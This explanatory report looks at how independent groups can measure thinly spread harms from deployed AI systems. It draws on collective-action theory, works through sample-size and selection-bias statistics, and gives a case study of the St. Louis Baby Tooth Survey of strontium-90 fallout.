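# Independent public measurement of diffuse harms from deployed AI

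## What diffuse harms are and why they attract little political attention

A diffuse harm is small or hard to notice for each person affected but large across a population. In 2025, for example, volunteers found that the grocery delivery service Instacart showed some shoppers a price a few cents higher than it showed others for the same item. If the difference came to 20 cents on a weekly order, a household would lose about $10 a year, too little to be worth suing over, but five million such households would lose about $52 million.

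Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in public use may also cause diffuse harms, for example when a chatbot gives false answers to a small share of its users, or when young workers find fewer job openings. The company that runs the system usually holds the records that would show how large the harm is, and it has little reason to publish them. Measurement is independent when someone other than the company designs and publishes it, such as volunteers, a charity, a newspaper or a university group. Whether these outsiders can show the harm is a separate question from whether showing it makes any difference, since a company can ignore a sound measurement and change course because of a weak one.

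This report uses a few recurring terms, most of them familiar from epidemiology. Exposure is contact with the suspected cause, here the higher price on the screen. The outcome is the injury or loss, here the extra money the household spends. A shopper who sees the higher price and buys another brand has been exposed without suffering that loss, so a campaign that collects a thousand screenshots has measured only exposure. Attribution means showing that a particular system caused the exposure or the outcome. Pricing software might explain a gap between two shoppers' prices, but so might a coupon, a different branch or a price change ten minutes earlier.

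The rate of harm is the number of harmful cases divided by a denominator, which is the total number of people, uses or outputs. Forty complaints about a chatbot amount to one per thousand users if forty thousand people used it, but one per million if forty million did, and often only the company knows how many people used it. Selection bias is error that arises when the people who take part or report differ from the population in a way that affects the result. For example, shoppers who already suspect a store of overcharging them are more likely to send in their receipts, so even if they are right about their own case, they may not be representative of other shoppers.

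Outsiders can collect data through an audit, which systematically tests how a deployed system behaves, for instance by having many people look up the same item in the same minute. They can also ask for data donation, in which volunteers hand over their own records from a service, such as receipts, trip histories or chat logs. An audit lets researchers control the conditions but mostly measures exposure. Donated records can come closer to measuring the outcome, though usually with more selection bias. When members of the public collect, supply or analyse the data, the work is called citizen science.

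### Individual, collective and societal harm

Courts mostly hear from individuals, so it matters who suffers a diffuse harm. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm by whose interest is set back. Her running example is a facial recognition system that works worse on people of colour. A person who is discriminated against as a result suffers an individual harm. The sum of these harms across all the people of colour the system is used on is a collective harm. The system also causes a societal harm, because it sets back the interest that everyone, including people it never scans, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

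On this scheme the grocery overcharge is a collective harm, because it is the sum of the households' losses. It would also be a societal harm if the practice eroded something people share, such as the expectation that a shop charges everyone the same price. False answers about an election seem societal, because people who never used the chatbot are also governed by whoever wins. Diffuse harms can therefore fall into different categories in Smuha's scheme, since "diffuse" describes how thinly a harm is spread, not whose interest it damages.

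Two obstacles that Smuha identifies apply to both cases. The first is the knowledge gap. People do not notice the harm because they cannot see how the system works, or sometimes even that a company is using one, and if they do notice, they struggle to prove the cause. The second is the threshold problem, which arises when the harm to one person is too small to be worth challenging. She adds that people often consent to a practice in exchange for a convenience. Their consent can prevent them from bringing a claim, and it does nothing for third parties whom the practice hurts. The damage may also appear only after years of repetition, and so many developers and operators may have contributed that none of them feels responsible.

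Environmental law faced most of these problems earlier. One discharge into a river may do little, the injury may take years to appear, and a person living downstream may never learn of it. European lawmakers responded by treating a clean environment as an interest of society at large, whose protection does not depend on whether some individual is able and willing to sue. Smuha points to the European Environment Agency, which gathers and publishes independent information about the state of the environment, and to the rights introduced by the Aarhus Convention. Anyone may request environmental information from a public authority without giving a reason, comment on decisions that affect the environment, and challenge unlawful ones, without proving personal injury. Public authorities must also assess the likely effects of large projects before approving them. For AI, Smuha proposes a similar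 public body to monitor its effects on society, and similar rights to information, participation and access to the courts that do not depend on individual harm.

The analogy is imperfect, as Smuha concedes, because an oil spill is easier to measure than a decline in the rule of law. She proposes breaking the abstract interest down into components, as existing rule-of-law indices do, but this leaves a good deal to the judgment of whoever picks the components. Overcharges and false answers are easier to measure because one can count them. In her reading, the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contained neither the monitoring body nor the rights, though legislators could still amend the draft when she wrote. In the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay *Needed* (2024), Karine Gentelet similarly complains that European, Canadian and American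 plans set guardrails against harms that regulators anticipate but have no early warning system for what citizens experience. Independent measurers try to do part of that job without an agency's mandate, budget or access.

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) has since extended the argument to AI systems that break no rules. Its *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) covers effects that build up when lawful products influence what information circulates, how people interpret it and what they choose. It says that "A single recommendation is not harmful", but that a million of them, all optimised toward the same behaviour and running continuously across a population, may be. In one example, a shopping site's recommender system learns that urgency increases sales, so the site shows more limited-time offers with deferred payment and fewer comparisons of long-term cost. Each offer is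 lawful, and any individual customer has only a weak case against the site.

Kommerskollegium gives two reasons why regulators miss diffuse harms. Legally, harm to behaviour or judgement is hard to define, prove and attribute. Institutionally, market surveillance authorities oversee products and platform regulators oversee services, but no authority is responsible for the effect on society. European law already takes scale into account by putting extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users, but Kommerskollegium finds no enforceable threshold at which the slow accumulation of lawful effects would trigger action. It proposes fuller use of existing law, with better access to data, rather than new legislation. It adds that any new measure must rest on an assessment showing that regulators can monitor, measure and verify the effects. That condition is reasonable but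 may be hard to meet, because if no authority is responsible for the effects, none has the job of measuring them.

Kommerskollegium's evidence is uneven. It cites very large field experiments, one of them on 61 million people, to show that algorithmic systems change behaviour offline. It also concedes that researchers still dispute the size of effects such as filter bubbles, in which people see mainly what fits their existing views, and that there is little systematic measurement of the consequences for trade. Field experiments that large need the platform's cooperation, which independent groups tend to lack.

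### Why large groups stay unorganised

The overcharged households in the grocery example lose a total of $52 million a year. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that members of such a large group generally will not act together to get their money back, even if all of them are rational and want it. Each member can see that one contribution makes no noticeable difference, and that they will benefit anyway if the others succeed. Suppose a campaign costing $1 million would end the overcharge. A household that gives $1 pays for a millionth of the campaign, and if the campaign succeeds, it saves $10 a year whether it gave or not. The company stands to lose the whole $52 million a year and can be expected to spend accordingly to keep it.

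Olson allowed that small groups sometimes manage to act together, and that large ones can if they have coercion or "selective incentives", rewards that go only to those who contribute, such as cheap insurance for members of a farm organisation. Consumers have neither, and he placed them among the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence. He also held that the problem persists even when everybody in the group agrees about the goal and the means. Shoppers who do not know that others pay less lack even that agreement. They resemble the future victims of gun violence, who cannot yet know who they are and whom *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, an undated Princeton teaching chapter, gives as an example of poor organisation.

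James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, put the losers and the winners into one scheme. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the 1980 book that Wilson edited, sets it out as a question about where the costs and benefits of a policy fall:

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
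| **Costs spread widely** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

A tax loophole is typical of client politics. The beneficiaries lobby for it, and everyone else pays slightly more tax without noticing. A rule against the grocery price differences would be entrepreneurial politics, because it would save millions of households a few dollars each and impose serious costs on a handful of companies. The label reflects the idea that such a rule needs somebody to campaign for people who have not organised themselves.

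Wilson's scheme assumes that people can tell where the costs and benefits lie. DeLong reports an objection from another reviewer, Peter Schuck, who asked what happens in the common situation where no one knows. Diffuse harms from AI systems usually start out in that situation. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* drops the distinction between concentrated and diffuse because politics partly determines who bears the costs, and instead sorts issues by whether each side has organised. Under either scheme, new information about who is losing what could move an issue from one category to another.

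### What a measurement can do for an entrepreneur

The standard reply to Olson is that a "policy entrepreneur" can supply the missing organisation. This is a politician, campaigner or official who puts time and reputation into a cause in the hope of gaining votes or standing, or simply of achieving the result. Olson answered in a 1971 appendix that, in a large group, such a person still cannot raise the money by voluntary agreement and has to invent selective incentives. He granted that politicians seeking votes will sometimes legislate for people with no organisation, but maintained that organised groups do better.

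The history of American environmental policy suggests that Olson was too pessimistic. The benefits of clean air are spread thinly over millions of people, yet the groups that campaigned for it survived and won. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, traces their income to foundation grants, lawyers' fees recovered under environmental statutes, calendars and group discounts for members, and many small donations from people who wanted to save a rainforest. Melnick calls Olson's model "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete".

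According to an account that Melnick quotes, organising consumers would have been nearly impossible, so the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader instead labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer. The press spread the labels, and candidates used them against incumbents. After this had worked several times, a label alone was enough to worry some legislators.

A measurement could serve an entrepreneur in much the same way. People learn from it that they are among those who lost out, and it attaches a figure and a company's name to what they had only suspected. But the measurement is itself a collective good, since everybody can use the finding and only a few do the work. Even so, sending in a receipt takes a volunteer far less effort than running a campaign, so a group too scattered to lobby may still be able to measure its losses.

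There is some evidence that bad news about a company shifts opinion. In *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some read an article about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy gained access to private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Others read a neutral article about a retailer. The scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the United States and by 0.10 in Britain. The shift was about as large among people on the right as among people on the left, and anger helped produce it.

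It is doubtful how far this result applies to diffuse harms. The experiment recorded opinions and intentions but did not test whether they lasted or led to action. Its story also had a villain and a betrayal, which a table of average overcharges lacks. Political scientists have mostly used the term "focusing event" for a sudden episode that forces an issue onto the agenda and whose harms are concentrated in one place or community. Culpepper and colleagues drop the requirement of concentrated harm because it would exclude financial crises and pandemics. Even so, outrage has a mixed record of leading to new policy, especially in the United States, according to the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*.

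### From detection to change

A campaign against a diffuse harm has to detect the harm, attribute it to a particular system, be believed, mobilise people and obtain a change, and it can fail at any of these five steps. If too few shoppers take part in a price test, a gap of a few cents may not stand out from ordinary price variation. A clear gap may turn out to come from the supermarkets' own price lists rather than the system being tested. A correct and well-attributed result may persuade nobody if the company says the volunteers went looking for bad results and they cannot show otherwise. People may believe the result and still do nothing about a loss of $10 a year. Or they may mobilise and win only a hearing, or a rule that the responsible agency stops enforcing as attention moves on. Melnick recounts that Marver Bernstein described this drift in American regulatory commissions in 1955.

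The first three steps concern whether anyone has shown the harm, and the last two concern whether showing it made a difference. The steps can happen out of order. For example, a company that fears bad publicity may withdraw a product, and a campaign can then claim a political success before anyone has established whether the product caused the harm.

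## How many people it takes to detect a thinly spread harm

Whether a campaign can detect a harm depends on how large the harm is next to the ordinary variation between people. Suppose again that pricing software adds 20 cents to a household's weekly grocery order. One household spends $60 that week and another $180, for reasons that have nothing to do with the software. To find the 20 cents in their bills, researchers have to compare overcharged households with others, and both groups must be large enough for the unrelated differences to even out. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

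n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

Here δ is the difference the researchers hope to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if there is one. Because the ratio is squared, halving δ quadruples the sample needed. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) remind heart surgeons planning trials of this in *Statistical primer*.

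*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives 63 people per group for detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. An effect one-tenth that size, 0.05 standard deviations, requires a hundred times as many people, about 6,300 per group. If weekly grocery orders have a standard deviation of $50, the 20-cent grocery overcharge is an effect of 0.004 standard deviations, and detecting it requires about 980,000 households per group.

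A campaign with only 500 households per group will probably find nothing. If it does find something, the figure will be badly wrong, because with a sample that small the gap has to exceed $6.20 to be statistically significant, which is 31 times the true overcharge. Naqvi and colleagues warn more generally that when a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, a significant result is likely to exaggerate it.

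Large companies have the same problem when they try to measure whether their advertising works. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large online experiments with American retailers and brokerages. In a typical retail campaign, the adverts had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return, while sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment on two million people would usually detect such an effect, but one on 200,000 would miss it 74% of the time. The experimenters had each customer's purchase records and could decide at random who saw the adverts, whereas independent groups usually lack both advantages.

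Rare injuries are just as hard to detect. When the outcome either happens or does not, the formula becomes

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates. Suppose that 10 people in 10,000 ordinarily suffer some injury in a year, and that using an AI system raises this to 11. Each group then needs about 1.6 million people. At that size researchers would expect roughly 1,640 injuries in one group and 1,810 in the other, which is just enough of a gap to stand out. With 100,000 people per group they would expect 100 and 110, and chance alone produces a gap that large about half the time. Yet if a billion people used the system, it would injure 100,000 more of them every year.

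### Measuring exposure instead

It takes far fewer people to detect that the software is showing different prices. Suppose that 8% of shoppers see a different price for the same item, and that 40 shoppers, effectively a random sample, look it up at the same moment. The chance that none of them sees the different price is 0.92⁴⁰, or just under 4%, so the chance that at least one does is about 96%. With only ten shoppers, it is still 57%.

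Comparing the price of a single item takes fewer people than comparing household bills because it removes the background variation. A household's weekly bill depends on its income, its appetite and whether relatives are visiting, but the price of one jar of peanut butter in one shop at three o'clock should be the same for everybody. Even one deviation is therefore informative, provided the testers have ruled out ordinary explanations.

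A test with 40 shoppers can show that the practice exists, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common it is. If three of them see the odd price, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from under 2% to about 20%. Estimating the share to within one percentage point would take about 2,800 shoppers. If none of the 40 saw the odd price, that would not prove much either, since they would all miss a price shown to 7% of customers about one time in twenty.

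The main drawback of the shortcut is that other research has to establish the link from exposure to injury. For prices the link is fairly simple, although the testers still need to know how many people bought at the higher price. For false answers from a chatbot it is much less simple, because the injury depends on how many people believed the answer and what they then did. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's first-order effects, such as whether its output is accurate, from second-order effects on the people who use it. It argues that the standard tests measure first-order effects and are a poor guide to second-order ones.

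Radiation researchers have faced this problem for decades. Because of it, the organisers of the St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey looked for strontium-90 in children's teeth instead of counting cancers. According to *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population After a Nuclear Accident*, detecting a 5% rise in cancer risk, corresponding to a dose of 100 millisieverts, would take two perfectly matched populations of 100,000 people. For doses of 10 millisieverts or less, *Health Risk and Biological Effects of Cardiac Ionising Imaging* gives a figure of more than five million people.

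Regulators therefore measure the dose and assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to it, even at levels where nobody can observe any effect. *Effective dose in medicine* defends this as the best available approach, but concedes that proof would require tens of millions of people with known exposures, and matched controls. The estimates could be two or three times too high or too low. That may be good enough for deciding whether to act, since an estimated 100,000 extra injuries would still be a serious problem if the true number were 35,000. But a group that counts a chatbot's false answers needs a comparable estimate of how often a false answer leads to harm, and a company can accept the count but deny the harm by disputing that estimate.

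### Why a million volunteers can mislead

If small samples are the obstacle, recruiting more volunteers seems the obvious remedy. It often fails, for a reason that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng put into a formula. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the gap between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population is always

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

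where N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who took part, and σ is again the standard deviation. The new term, ρ (rho), is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and the answer a person would give. If overcharged shoppers are keener than others to send in their receipts, ρ is positive and the sample overstates the problem. The formula is plain algebra and needs no assumption about how people came to take part, though it does assume that they report accurately.

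Suppose that half of a population of 100 million have paid too much, and that a million people volunteer their receipts. If 10.5 in every thousand overcharged people volunteer, compared with 9.5 in every thousand of the others, the correlation between being overcharged and volunteering is 0.005. The error in the estimate is this correlation times the square root of the ratio of non-volunteers to volunteers (9.95) times the standard deviation (0.5), or about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate from the volunteers' receipts would therefore be that 52.5% of people paid too much. The textbook margin of error for a sample of a million is 0.1 percentage points, but the volunteers' estimate is off by as much as a random sample of about 400 people would typically be.

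Adding volunteers helps only to the extent that it raises the share of the population who take part. For a given correlation, the equivalent random sample is roughly n/(N − n) divided by ρ². A million volunteers from a country of 10 million would therefore be equivalent to about 4,400 random respondents, compared with 400 in the larger country. Reducing the correlation helps more. Meng notes that cutting it by a fifth raises the equivalent sample by more than half.

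Correlations of this size do occur. Meng estimated one of about −0.005 between responding to a large survey on the 2016 American presidential election and supporting Donald Trump. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the estimate for 2024 and found about −0.003 after adjusting for turnout, even though the pollsters had matched their respondents to the adult population. Before the turnout adjustment, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were as informative as a random sample of 19, and the 88 in Wyoming were as informative as a random sample of 17.

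A survey of COVID-19 vaccination that Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook did worse. It collected about 250,000 responses a week. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared it with official counts and found that by May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. An Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people tracked the official figure well. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a random list of addresses and lent tablets to people who had no internet at home. The Facebook survey had too few people without degrees and did not correct for it. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India the international version, with about 25,000 respondents, was off by 37 points on average, while a designed survey of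 2,700 people was off by 14.

Bradley and colleagues could measure these errors only because health authorities had counted the doses. Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, since everyone in it took part. For most AI harms, the only comparable count, if there is one, is in the company's records. A campaign that wants to know how common a harm is would therefore usually do better to pay for a random sample of a thousand people than to recruit a million volunteers. Self-selection matters much less for showing that a practice exists at all, because two verified screenshots of different prices are equally good evidence no matter who took them.

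### Harms that disappear in the average

Even a representative sample can miss a serious harm if researchers look only at the average. For example, a chatbot's diet advice might make no difference to most users but lower a health score by half a standard deviation in the 2% who have kidney disease. The average effect across all users would be 0.01 standard deviations, and a study of users in general would need about 157,000 people per group to detect it. If researchers knew to study only people with kidney disease, they would need 63 per group.

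An outside group usually does not know which subgroup to test. It could test 20 subgroups separately, but at the ordinary 5% standard there is a 64% chance that at least one test will produce a false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20 for each test, which raises the requirement from 63 people per group to about 120. Twenty comparisons of two groups each then take about 4,800 people, still a small fraction of the number needed to find the effect in the overall average. This works only if one of the 20 is the affected subgroup, and the outside group may not have recorded the detail that defines it.

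Gains for other users can hide the harm altogether. If the advice improved the scores of the other 98% by 0.02 standard deviations, the average effect would be slightly positive, and a large enough study would correctly show that users benefit on average. Similarly, a company that charges half its customers 20 cents more and the other half 20 cents less can truthfully say that its average price has not changed.

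### When nearly everyone is exposed

To attribute an injury to a system, researchers have to compare people it reached with people it did not, and a popular product may have reached almost everyone. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that when a whole population shares an exposure, the usual comparisons of sick and healthy people will not find it, only whatever makes some people more susceptible than others. For example, if every adult in a country smoked a pack a day, researchers would attribute lung cancer to genes.

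If a search engine puts AI-written answers at the top of everyone's results, the only people left for comparison are those who avoid the search engine, and they probably differ from its users in age, education and other ways. The answers may affect them too, since they still talk to people who read them. Similarly, a young applicant can lose a job opening to software she has never used, which is one reason labour-market studies tend to compare occupations rather than users.

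Even slight differences between the groups being compared can hide a small effect. Lewis and Rao imagine an advert that breaks even if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, a simple comparison of the two groups would show a gap 600 times the real effect. Lewis and Rao write "10% higher", but the calculation works only with percentage points.

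Random assignment removes this bias, because chance alone decides who gets the system. Companies can do it with millions of customers, and outsiders can do it on a small scale, for example by paying a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers to give up a service for a month. Outsiders can also set up test accounts that differ only in one randomly assigned detail, such as location or purchase history. If prices then differ with that detail, the testers can attribute the difference to it without the company's help. However, random assignment doesn't reduce the noise. Lewis and Rao (2015) conclude that an informative advertising experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks. Random assignment also misses effects that reach people through others, since a volunteer who gives up a chatbot still lives among people who use it.

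A staggered launch can provide a temporary comparison group. If average weekly bills rise by $1.50 in cities where a pricing system has started and by $1.30 in cities still waiting for it, the estimated effect is the 20-cent difference, assuming bills would otherwise have risen equally in both. That assumption is doubtful if the company chose to start in its fastest-growing markets. The sample also carries less information than its size suggests, because households in one city share wages, weather and competing shops. The correction given by Naqvi and colleagues divides the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people per cluster (here, a city) and ICC is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. With an ICC of only 1%, a million households in 100 cities carry about as much information as 9,900 independent ones. Outsiders need to start collecting data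 before the launch, because the comparison group disappears once the last city has the system.

If a system launches everywhere at once, researchers can only compare the same population before and after, and they have to rule out other changes at the time, such as inflation or a holiday. A sharp jump on the launch date is easier to attribute to the system than a slow drift, and tests run on complaints as they accumulate can detect such a jump. But many diffuse harms would probably grow slowly.

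A constant bias cancels out in a before-and-after comparison, which makes the method attractive for volunteer projects. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, used this argument to defend the Facebook vaccination survey, which they helped to run. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination but said they had designed it to follow trends and compare places. By early May 2021 its ranking of the American states agreed closely with the official one, and by that summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank them equally well.

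Bradley and colleagues replied in effect that the bias had not stayed constant. The survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so anyone using it to measure the rise in vaccination would have overstated it by more than ten points. Both sides seem to be right about the use they had in mind, but a before-and-after test of a harm has to measure the size of the change, which the survey got wrong. Volunteer projects on AI systems may have even less stable samples, because different people start sending in receipts once a newspaper reports that a shop overcharges some customers.

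## The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey

At least one volunteer project succeeded in tracking a change over time. Between 1958 and 1970 families, most of them in and around St. Louis, Missouri, gave about 320,000 baby teeth to scientists who wanted to know how much radioactive fallout from nuclear weapons tests children were absorbing. The survey answered that question convincingly. There is much weaker evidence that it led to the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, as many accounts claim.

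The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, had been secretly studying fallout in human tissue since the early 1950s. Its Project Sunshine collected more than 1,500 human samples, according to *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021). Many came from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that public health agencies openly collect milk teeth. The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, which local scientists and other residents had founded that spring, took up the idea in December. More than half of its 185 founding members were women, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Members had a local reason to worry, because the US Public Health Service tested milk from five cities and found the most strontium-90 in St. Louis, according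 to *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* in the history magazine The Appendix.

### From fallout to teeth

Strontium-90 is a radioactive isotope formed in nuclear explosions. A large explosion carries it into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring it down onto pasture. Strontium behaves chemically much like calcium, so grass takes it up from the soil, cows pass it into their milk, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. In its booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* (about 1960), the Committee attributed roughly half of the strontium-90 in the human diet to milk.

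The crown of a tooth hardly changes once it has formed, whereas bone keeps renewing its mineral. About a third of a baby incisor's crown forms before birth and the rest in infancy, and the child sheds the tooth at around seven. An incisor shed in 1959 therefore reflected the strontium in a child's diet around 1952, several years before the Public Health Service began testing milk.

Harold Rosenthal, who ran the tooth laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, set out the relationship in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*. With his figures for a bottle-fed child, it comes to

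strontium in incisor ≈ (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.8) × strontium in milk ≈ 0.64 × strontium in milk

where both amounts are relative to calcium. The first product covers the 32% of the crown that forms before birth. The mother's whole diet has about 1.6 times as much strontium per gram of calcium as milk does, but her body and the placenta hold most of it back, and the level in the foetus is only 18% of the level in her diet. The second product covers infancy, when milk is the whole diet and the level in the new tooth is about 80% of the level in the milk. Rosenthal chose the 80% as an intermediate value, so the formula is partly an estimate. But when he plotted incisors from children born between 1951 and 1963 against the strontium in local milk, they fell close to a straight line, as they should if the strontium came from the milk.

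### Collecting and testing the teeth

Louise Reiss, a physician with the city's health department, directed the collection. Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries, drugstores and dentists' offices, and children's television programmes appealed for teeth. In spring 1960 the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week, and the Committee received 10,000 teeth in a month. Each child got a badge reading "I gave my tooth to science", and some asked in their letters for the 50 cents the tooth fairy would have paid.

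Volunteers used the form that came with each tooth as its file card. They numbered the card, telephoned the family if anything was missing, and clipped it to an envelope holding the tooth. The scientists could use the cards to sort teeth by the child's date of birth, home area, and whether the child had been breastfed or bottle-fed. Volunteer dentists then noted the state of the root and any cavities or fillings. The quality of the work varied. One dentist who had sorted about a hundred boxes complained that the last three were the worst he had seen, with bent cards and some cards backward.

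The laboratories could not measure the strontium in a single tooth accurately, so they pooled teeth of the same type from children with similar birth dates, homes and feeding. They removed decay and fillings, ground up and dissolved the teeth, and measured strontium-90 in picocuries per gram of calcium. (A picocurie is an amount of radioactive material in which about two atoms decay each minute.) A commercial laboratory in New Jersey, Isotopes Incorporated, made the early measurements. Washington University's laboratory, which had a federal grant of $197,454, began operating in 1961.

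### What the teeth showed

Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Her paper, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, covered 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in the second half of 1951 averaged 0.188 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, and those from children born in the second half of 1954 averaged 0.588, just over three times as much. Reiss also found that teeth and bones growing in the same environment take up strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so shed teeth could replace bone samples, which scientists could get only from autopsies.

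Readings kept rising as younger children lost their teeth. In 1963 Rosenthal reported a sevenfold increase between children born in 1951 and those born in 1957. Readings from incisors peaked at 10.6 picocuries in children born around the end of 1963, about 56 times Reiss's figure for late 1951. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) gives the figure that most popular accounts use, a fiftyfold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963. The multiple is imprecise because the 1950 level was close to zero, and Alvarez and Mangano cite a range of 20 to 80.

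The strontium-90 in the teeth was unusually easy to trace. It comes from nuclear fission, and bomb tests were the only plausible source of so much of it over so wide an area. The timing also fits the pause in testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from late 1958 until the autumn of 1961. *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Northern Finland* (Rytomaa, 1972) reports that levels rose steadily in the teeth of children born from 1952 to 1958, rose no further in those born from 1959 to 1961, and rose sharply in those born in 1962 and 1963. Researchers could not tell from the teeth which country's bombs had contaminated a particular child, but this mattered less for a treaty that would bind all three countries.

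The survey measured children's exposure but did not establish how many would develop cancer. Around 1971 Rosenthal still called the biological effects of such levels unknown. Yvonne Logan, who took over the survey from Reiss, recalled that the organisers had wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years. They never did, because they could not test single teeth accurately, and a result from pooled teeth cannot be matched to one person's medical history. Later estimates of deaths from fallout vary widely. Alvarez and Mangano cite a federal estimate of 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans from worldwide fallout and an economist's estimate of 395,000 to 695,000 excess American deaths from the Nevada tests alone.

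In 2001 staff at Washington University found roughly 100,000 untested teeth, and the university gave them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, a group mainly concerned with nuclear reactors. The group compared 20 incisors from men who had died of cancer by the age of 50 with 40 from healthy men and found more than twice as much strontium-90 in the teeth of the men who had died. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small. Mangano, who directs the group, called its cancer results "not yet conclusive", and by 2021 nobody had tried to replicate them. Researchers at Harvard are now using the collection to study how early exposure to metals and other hazards affects health decades later.

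### Credibility

Critics could use the organisers' politics to dismiss the survey. Barry Commoner, a Washington University biologist and one of the Committee's founders, had helped the chemist Linus Pauling draft a 1957 petition against testing, which more than 9,000 scientists signed. Pauling later spoke in support of the survey. During the Cold War, scientists like them risked being taken for communist sympathisers, as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had been. The Committee presented itself as a source of facts from which citizens could draw their own conclusions, but Alvarez and Mangano, who admire the survey, describe it as a deliberate combination of research and politics.

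To protect the results, the organisers had volunteers collect and catalogue the teeth and left the measurements to professional laboratories. The deans of two dental schools joined other scientists in an advisory group, and the federal government paid for the university laboratory. Reiss and Rosenthal published in scientific journals, where reviewers and readers could examine their methods. Critics who distrusted Commoner therefore still had to find a fault in the measurements. Scientists in Czechoslovakia, West Germany, Britain and the Nordic countries also found sharp increases in strontium-90 in children's teeth. These studies are probably the best answer to the charge of bias, because the St. Louis activists had no part in collecting or measuring the teeth.

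The donors were not a random sample, but this probably did little to distort the results, because a constant selection bias would not have affected the trend. The teeth had also formed about seven years before the families sent them in, so parents alarmed by the publicity could no longer change what their babies had drunk. However, the level in St. Louis was not typical of the whole country. Incisors from children born in California in the late 1950s contained only about half as much strontium-90.

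The survey handled consent better than Project Sunshine, since parents sent in the teeth themselves and knew what the scientists would measure. It is less clear that they agreed to the later research, since a parent who mailed a tooth in 1960 could hardly have expected researchers to look for the child in death records and voter rolls half a century later. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* project now asks surviving donors to take part and lets them opt out.

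### The test ban

The Appendix credits the survey with persuading President John F. Kennedy to sign the treaty. John Gilster, who worked on the original study, told Medical Xpress (2009), "We were given credit for stopping nuclear testing". In the usual account, Louise Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented the findings to a Senate committee, and the treaty followed. The *New York Times* obituary of Louise Reiss, which The Pinky Show reproduces, dates his testimony to June 1963, two months before the signing.

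Documents from that summer suggest a different order of events. Negotiators initialled the treaty in Moscow on 25 July, and it was signed there on 5 August, according to the Federation of American Scientists newsletter *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963). On 18 August the Democrat and Chronicle's *Quick Approval Seen For Test Ban Treaty* (1963) reported that the treaty was heading for "overwhelming ratification" with the unanimous backing of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Committee did not submit the statement that bears Eric Reiss's name until 21 August. The Senate consented to the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and Kennedy completed ratification in October.

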